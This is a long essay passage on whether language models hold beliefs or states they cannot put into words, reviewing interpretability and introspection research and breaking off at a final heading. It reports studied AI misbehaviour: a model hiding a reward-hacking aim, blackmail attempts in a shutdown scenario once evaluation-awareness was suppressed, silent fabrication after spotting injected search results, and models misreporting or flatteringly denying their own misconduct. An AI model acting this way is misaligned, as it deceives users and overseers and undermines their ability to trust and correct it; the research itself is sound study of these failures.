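English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few of them could give a rule for the order of adjectives. Language models follow the same order. If every such skill counts as a belief, both people and models have many beliefs they cannot put into words.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing truths about it. Applying a truth also takes skill, he said, so if every skill required knowing a further truth, nobody could ever start. On this view, the adjective skill is not a belief, so it is not an example of a belief that has no words. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold instead that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride a bicycle, and grasps that way in practice even if she can't describe it. But if that is what she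 knows, she can say it by riding past and calling out "This is how you do it". She can use "this" to refer to the way she is riding because she is in the right context, which the Ancient Greek who never came across Diet Pepsi was not.

A skill that cannot be put into words also need not be a belief under the working definition, because it can guide what a model does without representing anything as true. Hofweber raises this possibility for honeybees, whose inner states may carry information about nectar without having content that could be true or false. Schwitzgebel's definition of belief* excludes such skills more directly, because a model must affirm what it believes* when asked.

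Still, an apparently pure skill can contain information that someone could state. The Othello model's activations, for example, showed which squares were black, and "this square is black" is either true or false. To find out whether a skill includes a belief, researchers would have to look for a representation of such information, then change it and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires.

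The assistant's preference for the Courier might be a skill that involves no opinion of either paper. Suppose training has made the assistant good at picking stories that readers finish, that readers tend to finish stories with early quotations, and that the Courier puts its quotations early. The assistant might then pick the Courier's stories without representing anything about whether the Herald is reliable. If the reader asked why it distrusts the Herald, the accurate answer would be that it doesn't. It might be unable to describe the pattern it follows, but it could sort twenty stories for her and say "I choose them like this". She could then check where the quotations come in the stories it chose.

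## What models represent but do not say

Nobody can list the beliefs a model has no words for, but researchers can look for information that a model has and doesn't state. They ask a question whose answer they already know, or plant a concept in the model, and then compare the model's activations with its reply. In most of these experiments, ordinary English could express the missing information, so the results show how much a model can leave out even when it has the words.

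### Facts that a model ranks but does not produce

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have information that favours the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and define it so that researchers can measure it. They take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and use the model to give every answer a score. The model's knowledge, relative to that way of scoring, is

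K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer).

If K is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. An external scoring method may use only the model's observable token probabilities. An internal method may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

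One of the researchers' questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and these probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three. The researchers then showed the model each answer and measured how likely it was to call the answer true. This measure ranked five pairs correctly, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 0.98. A probe on the model's activations ranked all eight correctly.

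The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had a language model grade them all. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not memorize the answers.

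The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. This gap is relative, so if the best external method ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ordered 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies between models.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. This limits how much accuracy can improve through more sampling. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure that the correct answer was among the candidates, accuracy reached 32%.

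Gekhman and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe found. They also did not check related facts, such as whether a model that represents Paris as the capital of France also represents it as being in France. The study therefore gives good evidence that the model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition, but none that it meets their coherence or use conditions. Calling the result hidden belief would go too far, but the result does refute the idea that a model's answers contain everything it has learned.

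The missing answers, such as "Volvo Buses", were also easy to say. Asking the model to judge an answer was the best external method for every model and type of question, so a reader who wants to know why the assistant passed over the Herald might learn more by suggesting reasons than by asking for one. But she should include some false reasons, since Gemma was just as ready to accept "BMW Group".

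### A planted concept that a model denies

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a self-report, which concerns the model itself rather than a fact about the world, such as who makes a bus. They used concept injection on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. While the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, they added the activation pattern for a concept, such as cats or death, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message.

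The model could detect the injection only from the stored results of its earlier processing, which attention draws on. The researchers had fixed the wording of the first exchange in advance, so its text contained no sign of the injection, and the injection had ended before the question was asked.

The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes". It was 0.2% without a planted concept and 0.3% with one, so anyone who read only the model's answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model like this one could have access to its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper on concept injection. With the document, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% when a concept was planted and to only 0.8% when none was.

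The logit lens revealed a much stronger signal inside the model. The signal appeared around layer 48, well after the last layer the researchers had added anything to, and was strongest in layers 58 to 62. In those layers, the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% after an injection. The signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Training on human feedback may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, or the model may fall back on "no" when a question is unlike anything it was trained on. The study did not test either explanation.

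The injection may simply have made the model more inclined to say "yes", so the researchers also tested unrelated questions. Answers to plain factual questions hardly changed, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. However, answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about the injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from uncertainty.

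Better evidence comes from asking the model which concept the researchers had planted. It had to choose from a numbered list of nine, whose order changed between trials. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one can learn about the planted concept from the model's choice. Guessing would score 0 and perfect identification 3.17. At layer 62 the score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it, and the best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66. With the document, the model nearly always picked "programming" when that was the planted concept, but it also picked it in 43% of trials overall. It almost never identified cats or bread.

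The document does not reliably produce accurate answers either, because a prompt that encourages a model to report on itself can also encourage it to make things up. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless Latin filler text helped more than the document did, giving 84% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model then claimed to detect an injection in 97% of the trials without one.

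A model can correctly answer "yes" without recognising that a concept was injected. If the concept of death is still present in its activations, the model can truthfully answer that death seems salient without representing that anybody put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the model can report the intervention, not that it monitors its own thoughts.

It is also unclear whether the model believes that it contains a planted concept. The signal fades before it can guide the answer under the plain prompt but affects the answer quite strongly when the document is included, so the state is closer to a belief with the document. Vocabulary is not the problem in either context, because the model only has to say "yes".

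### How the Jacobian lens works

A probe detects only what the researcher has trained it to detect, and the logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that needs no list of target facts and corrects for the difference between layers. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

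Take an activation h at layer ℓ and change it by a small amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation, both at the same word position and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is approximately proportional to the cause:

change in h_final ≈ (∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ) δ.

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in the final activation changes per unit change in each number in the middle activation.

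A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things together. If the text asks how many legs a spider has, pushing the activation towards "spider" makes the model more likely to say "eight". That reflects what this text does with the concept, not a general tendency to say "spider". The researchers therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of an earlier position t and a position t′ that is the same or later:

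J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The average keeps what the texts have in common, which is the tendency of an activation to make the model say a certain word sooner or later. The last step turns the result into scores for words, using the model's output matrix W:

z = W · norm(J_ℓ h),

where norm is a rescaling step that the model always applies before its output. Without J_ℓ, this is essentially the logit lens. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers give "spider" a high score, although the word occurs neither in the prompt nor in the answer.

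The product W J_ℓ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction in which an activation can point, called a lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of lens vectors could reproduce any activation at all. To pick out a meaningful part, Gurnee and colleagues allow only mixtures of a few vectors, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts:

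h_J = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k ≤ 25.

The J-space is the set of all activations with this form. Any other activation can be split into a J-space part, which is the nearest such mixture, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in activations, and it is meaningful only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier, the top words are mostly noise, and later they are mostly the next word of the output.

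### The small part that carries reports

The researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" scored highly on the lens. They measured how far the activation pointed towards "Soccer" and towards "Rugby", swapped the two values and changed nothing else. Claude then said it had thought of rugby.

This result was partly guaranteed, since the lens vectors come from measurements of what makes the model say each word. A fairer test uses a representation of the concept obtained without the lens. The researchers asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space part, which typically contained only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same strength, and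 counted a swap as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

The remainder might still affect the answer indirectly, if later layers use it to write the concept back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers recorded how strongly the relevant lens vectors were active in an ordinary run. They then "clamped" these activations, holding them at the recorded values at every layer and position, while they swapped the remainder.

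They also ran a version in which the concept was an unspoken step toward an answer, as "spider" is toward "8". Here a swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new concept came first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item | Using an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
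| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The second column is more surprising because the way the lens is built does not guarantee it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the replacement affected an answer that did not name an animal. The same representations that let a model name a concept also take part in its reasoning, which matters because a belief has to guide more than speech.

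The 6–7% is a share of variance, which measures how much the numbers in the model's representations differ from one concept to another, not how many facts they represent. It therefore doesn't show that models can report only 6–7% of what they think. Every concept in the test had a name, so the remaining 93% or so was the rest of the model's representation of concepts like soccer or lightning, not a store of nameless ideas.

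### Asking puts the answer within reach

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same passage after two different questions. In one example, the passage breaks off where an adjective has to follow. When asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never came near the top of the lens scores while it read the passage. When Claude was asked instead for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared among the top words at three positions in the passage, and Claude gave it as its answer.

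The passage was identical both times, so only the question can explain the difference. The researchers got similar results with verb tense, British spelling and tone. In each case, the model's next word fitted the passage whichever question came first, so the model had the information and used it. But the name of the property became readable mainly when answering the question required it.

The model could therefore have put the information about the adjective into words all along, even when that information was outside the J-space. A researcher who looks at the J-space before asking will underestimate what the model can report.

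The study also tested whether the report and the behaviour rely on the same representation. Claude read passages with lines of a certain width and continued them, breaking its own lines at about the right place. This requires some record of how long the lines are, but no numbers appeared on the lens. When Claude was asked for the length of a line, it said 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, and Claude's answer changed to 65. Making the same replacement while Claude was continuing the passage did not change where it broke its lines.

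When Claude was given a passage in Spanish, the researchers could read "Spanish" in its internal representations whether it was naming the language or just continuing the text. After they replaced that representation with the one for "French", Claude said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

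If a belief guides both what a model says and what it does, it is hard to say what Claude believed about the passage after the swap, because one representation controlled its statements and reasoning and another controlled its writing. Normally the two agree, so the report "this is Spanish" is true, but it would not be evidence of what makes Claude write in Spanish. Similarly, in the Herald case, a question about the assistant's reasons could bring "bias" into the J-space, and the assistant could then sincerely report bias even though something else had determined its choice.

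### Comparison with human reports

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the human brain. On this theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read from. People can then talk about it and use it for new purposes.

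In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's leading proponents, find many parallels between models and people. They are particularly struck by the line-length example, in which information the model uses automatically becomes openly accessible when a task demands it. They also note that people often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes. In experiments on choice blindness, people who receive a different item from the one they chose may fail to notice, and then explain a choice they never made. Dehaene and Naccache suspect a similar gap between explanation and process in models, though they say the evidence is still insufficient. They cite earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

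They also list several differences. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly, and either gets in or doesn't. Their first draft said that the study had not shown this for the J-space. The Anthropic team then tested inputs that blended two countries, and found that the activations settled on one country or the other at about the depth where the J-space becomes meaningful. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, with about 25 active lens vectors against three or four items, but many of those vectors stand for aspects of the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. A remaining difference is that the brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions, which a model lacks within a single pass through its layers.

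The comparison is useful for understanding self-reports because a system can put into words only a small part of what it is processing, and which part depends on the task.

### Objections that a model does not voice

Some of the unspoken content looks much more like an opinion than a line length does. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes on which people disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When they then started its reply with the option it had not preferred, the word "BUT", in capitals, immediately became prominent on the lens. It was much weaker when they started the reply with the preferred option or a factual error, and also in a version of the model from before the training that turns it into an assistant.

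In 88% of cases, Claude went on to argue for the option it had been given. When the reply started with a factual error or a wrong statement of somebody else's preference, Claude defended the mistake only 3% of the time. A reader who saw only the argument about food prices would have no hint that Claude had preferred animal welfare a moment earlier. But she could find out by asking again in a new conversation, since Claude had stated the preference freely when the researchers first asked.

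In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read them, so it apparently took the results for a trick. Its reply did not mention the results or any suspicion about them, and instead reported other developments in the field that the model had invented.

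To test whether a suspicion like this affects behaviour, the researchers used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", Claude called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This representation comes closer to a belief than anything else in the study, because it concerned something true, the model could put it into words, and removing it changed what the model did. But Claude still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs, so the suspicion was only one of its reasons for behaving well.

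Training can also make a model hide something it represents. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim from users. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the ordinary logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

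### Why a list of words is not yet a belief

Someone who found the words "reward" and "bias" without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained the model would have to guess what the words meant. The lens produces a list of words without showing how they fit together. Such a list is neither true nor false, whereas a belief represents something as true. If the list for the assistant contained "Herald", "unreliable" and "quotations", the assistant might believe that the Herald is unreliable, be considering whether it is, or be keeping track of what the reader thinks.

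The lens can show incomplete words because each of its vectors belongs to a single token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues made a second version for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that stop just before it would occur and averaged the model's activations at that point. This version finds "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but it sometimes gives the final answer early and misses the intermediate steps. It also requires someone to choose the words in advance. The team made another version that produces whole phrases, but they had to train additional models for it.

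All these versions start from words or phrases that the model could produce. A concept that no words fit would either not show up clearly on the lens or show up as several loosely related words. Gurnee and colleagues report that the top words sometimes make no sense to them, and that they cannot tell whether this is due to noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something they have failed to recognise. The lens therefore cannot show whether models have beliefs that nobody could put into words.

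Limited evidence suggests that much of the rest of the activations represents grammar and other low-level features of the text. The researchers used another tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recurring patterns that people can try to interpret. Only a small fraction of the patterns lined up with the J-space, and the others mostly concerned these low-level features. In a separate test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. But with the strongest version of the removal, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero.

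Some of this bookkeeping may still count as belief under a broad definition. The record of line length is accurate, and it presumably guides where the model breaks its lines. But a state must pass tests such as Herrmann and Levinstein's to count as a belief, and lying outside the J-space does not help it pass. A trace of the previous word's grammar also lies outside the J-space.

Something can also be in the J-space without being a belief. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" appeared at the top of the lens's output. Claude was thinking of oranges, in whatever sense a model thinks, but this did not involve believing anything about them.

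The most informative experiment on the assistant would be to look for "unreliable" on the lens while it considers a story from the Herald, and replace that word with "reliable". If the assistant then praised the Herald and started to choose its stories, its stated opinion would be part of what guides its choices. If it praised the Herald but still chose the Courier every time, the result would be like Claude calling a passage French but continuing it in Spanish.

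## The case that access, not vocabulary, limits self-report

Even if the assistant has no word for the way the Herald arranges quotations, the reader could ask how many times out of 100 pairs of stories it would pick the Courier's. If its answer is badly wrong, the assistant probably has no access to the tendency it is trying to describe, since it needs no special vocabulary to give a number from 0 to 100.

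Some argue that access is the main limit on self-report because models often describe themselves poorly even when a number, a "yes" or an everyday word would be enough. A lack of vocabulary cannot explain those failures.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behave and then asked the models to predict the measurements. To test sycophancy, they had a model answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, with a user then insisting that a different answer was right. For each subject, they recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They also described the situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

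Each model's score is the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured ones, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B did this in the sycophancy test, where it predicted that it would never give in.

The other eight evaluations covered demographic bias, exam accuracy, exploiting a faulty marking scheme, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and extreme acts such as blackmail. The researchers tested twelve models, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, with and without reasoning. They chose their settings and wrote down their main claims using one part of the data, then scored the predictions once on the rest.

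A model can show self-knowledge only if its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to a model as

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. In some of the evaluations, then, there was plenty for a model to know about itself.

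| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asking about "you" | +0.04 |
| The same description, asking about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own record on other cases, read by the model | +0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, asking about "you" | +0.24 |
| The exact test items, asking about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
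| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact items, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Models predicted better when they had more information, but it made no difference whether the question was about them. With the exact items, asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about "you". The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour even better. Averaging may explain part of this, since it cancels out individual errors, but a comparison without averaging also found little advantage for a model's own predictions, which correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with another model's at +0.25.

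Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, which they apply to themselves. Predictions from the exact items added a little (+0.12) to what the average behaviour of other models already predicted, mainly in the tests of bias and sycophancy. This was the study's one possible sign of self-knowledge, but it could also be a general insight into the items that the other models happened not to share.

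Asking models about "you" did change the rates they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so the bias is towards flattering answers and not simply low ones. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results and present it as descriptive.

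The model's reasoning suggests why the wording matters. The model tends to answer a question about "you" with a policy, such as "I would not", and a prediction of exactly zero, but it tends to estimate how often assistants give in when asked about a typical one. An assistant that says it would never favour a newspaper because of its name may be stating a rule it endorses, which is weak evidence of how often it breaks the rule.

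Larger models did not clearly give better self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, frontier models scored only 0.02 higher than smaller ones, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement.

### Whether models withhold what they know

A model might be able to report how often it gives in to users but withhold the answer. Blandfort and Pawar therefore tried several ways of making the answer less incriminating.

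One was the list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in. Some lists include the sensitive behaviour and others leave it out, so the difference between the average counts estimates how often the model would engage in it, without the model having to admit to it. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. The researchers tried this on only the six smaller models and four of the evaluations, but they considered the result clear enough to drop the method.

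They also rewrote the questions in slang and added that models do this all the time. With this wording, Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying everything in the test with forbidden tools, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at +0.47. The same wording did not work on the other models. Spelling out exactly what the test measured made some denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for exploiting the marking scheme fell from 0.75 to zero once the question described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points.

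Models therefore do withhold information, at least on questions about misconduct. But when the denials stopped, the models mostly revealed information about assistants in general rather than about themselves. In the test with forbidden tools, every model gave the same flat denial about itself, while its answers about AI agents in general varied with the situation and partly matched its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar accept that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

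Noise is a less likely explanation. When the researchers repeated the same questions, the models' predictions agreed closely, with a reliability between 0.8 and 0.95. The models were consistently wrong, as one would expect if they were drawing on a fixed but generic picture.

The sycophancy test produced an odd exception, in which some models rated themselves most steadfast in the subjects where they gave in most. A model that gets the order backwards still has some information about it. The researchers used some subjects to check whether a model's answers were backwards and, if they were, reversed its answers for other subjects. When models had to choose between two sets of exact items, this correction raised the correlation from +0.23 to +0.35. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had the information but misreported it.

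Still, the same correction did not improve direct self-reports of sycophancy, but it raised the correlation for questions about AI agents in general from +0.13 to +0.18. Part of the information in the inverted answers may therefore have been general knowledge too. Blandfort and Pawar call the inverted answers a limited exception, and the correction slightly reduced accuracy on most other evaluations.

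### A rate that no single pass contains

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why a model might have no access to its own habits. When a model processes a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer it is about to give. Its weights determine how often it would give in across hundreds of different conversations, but that rate need not be represented in the activations of any one of them.

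Their training experiments fit this idea. They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own next response, such as its second word, using a method developed by Binder and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. If the activations already contain information about the next response, training only has to connect that information to the answer. The activations may not contain similar information about how often the model behaves in a given way.

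The researchers also fine-tuned models on records of how often they had answered "yes" to various families of questions. The models learned to predict these rates, but the training also changed how they answered, so their predictions could partly describe their behaviour before the training. What they had learned did not carry over broadly to other behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar offer the explanation as an interpretation because they did not examine activations. Someone could test it by training a probe to predict a model's rate from its activations while the model answers the question. If the probe succeeded where the model failed, the information would be present in the activations, and the failure would occur at a later step.

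People cannot observe their habits in a single moment either, but they can remember past occasions, whereas a model normally starts each conversation with no record of the others. Supplying the record improved the predictions, but the models in the study used their own records no better than other models' records.

### Rating a state that the question changes

If models struggle to report their habits only because habits stretch across many conversations, they should be better at describing a state that is present when they answer. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask* using mood ratings. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations, with another model playing the user. The researchers trained probes for four states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At every turn they asked the model to rate one of the states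 from 0 to 9, then deleted the question so it could not affect the rest of the conversation.

They read each probe twice, once over the model's reply before the question and again just before the model gave its rating. The earlier reading is the one that matters for learning how the conversation has affected the model, but it had little to do with the rating. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus went up on average while the probe scores for all three went down. Even where the earlier reading and the rating were clearly and positively related, the probe accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. The later reading accounted for 13.6%.

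The question about feelings itself changed the model's state, shifting the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message from the user. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much, so the change did not depend on asking about feelings.

When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating followed the probe for the same state more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating tracked the probe for interest far better than the probe for wellbeing.

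A richer vocabulary would not help here, because the models already had separate words for being happy and being interested, yet their ratings did not distinguish the two. The probes might have missed the states that the models were rating, though the researchers checked the probes by steering the models and having another model judge the results. A belief about a newspaper may also be steadier than a mood, but the study did not test this. Still, asking the assistant how much it distrusts the Herald on a scale from 0 to 9 may change the thing being measured.

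### Evidence that models have some access

Neither study shows that models have no access to their own states. Lindsey argues that they sometimes have it, and sets out four criteria for a self-report that demonstrates this. Three of the four are that the report must be accurate, grounded and internal. A grounded report is one that would have been different if the state had been different. For the report to be internal, the state must influence it without the model having to read its own earlier output and draw conclusions, as it might if it noticed that it kept mentioning bread.

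Finally, the model must have registered the state as its own before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is more likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It might answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. The sentence would be true, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought, since a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". He regards this as indirect evidence for the last criterion and does not claim to have established it.

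When Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capitals into Claude Opus 4.1, the model immediately reported noticing an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It did this before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Opus 4.1 also described the thought as overly intense, but nobody could check that description, and the model may have made it up.

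Another experiment tested whether a model consults its earlier states without being told to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. Claude said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude apparently checked what it had been representing before it replied, so its account of its intentions depended on an internal state. The check was also easy to fool, since Claude accepted a word it had never chosen.

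Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how a model detects an injection. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found features in later layers that promote the answer "no" by default. Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to it and suppress those later features, so the model can answer "yes".

Hahami and colleagues found that injections can push the model towards saying "yes" to anything. This could be a simpler explanation for the model's reports of injections, but if it were the only one, pushing the activations in the opposite direction should make "yes" less likely. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

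Withholding also plays a larger role in their results than in Blandfort and Pawar's. Training teaches assistants to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that it also teaches them to deny having thoughts. They removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%, but detections rose from 10.8% of injections to 63.8%, so the model had not been reporting most of the injections it could detect.

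The two studies can both be right because they tested reports of different things. An injected concept is present in the activations when the model answers, so removing an obstacle to reporting it can help. If a rate of behaviour is not represented there, the model has nothing specific to report, even if it is no longer reluctant to talk about that rate.

### What the models detect

An injection may also produce a correct "yes" without the model having learned much about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning its report depends on something inside it that nobody could work out from the input alone. It must also represent its own representations, not merely use them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number crossed a threshold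 would often be right without monitoring its thoughts.

Some apparent successes fail the first condition. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave a model text that conflicted with a stored belief, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France instead of Paris. They computed from the activations how strongly each belief prevailed, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the stored belief and 54% for the conflicting one. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% and 55% of the time, respectively. The model could therefore have done as well using the names alone, without drawing on its beliefs.

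Injection experiments meet the first condition because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial to these experiments, in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported such prompts as injected thoughts. Both models still failed to tell a manipulated prompt from a manipulated activation when given a separate option for each. Llama chose the activation option too often, and Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting that something is unusual but not where it came from. They could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders lack the necessary access.

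*Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues, in Singh and colleagues' summary, that a model can detect that something is wrong inside it without being able to identify the injected concept. Results from Macar and colleagues are consistent with this. After they removed the refusal direction, Gemma detected 63.8% of injected concepts but both detected and correctly named only 24.1%. Detection and naming also relied on largely separate mechanisms.

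When Gemma notices a thought but cannot say what it is about, the reason is probably not a lack of vocabulary, since the concepts were things like bread and orchids, which it has words for. But Macar and colleagues found a direction in the activations that helped to separate the concepts Gemma detected from those it missed, and concepts further along it tended to be more verbalisable by the study's measure (a correlation of 0.605). Concepts that are easier to put into words may therefore also be easier to notice, though the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

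Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They hold that a model has introspective access if its report depends on an internal change, does not rely on the model's own output, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. That is a reasonable use of the term, and the disagreement is partly about how much "introspection" should require. But a reader who asks the assistant about the Herald wants to know what it believes, and she would not learn that from a report that something unusual is going on.

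### Information that does not reach the answer

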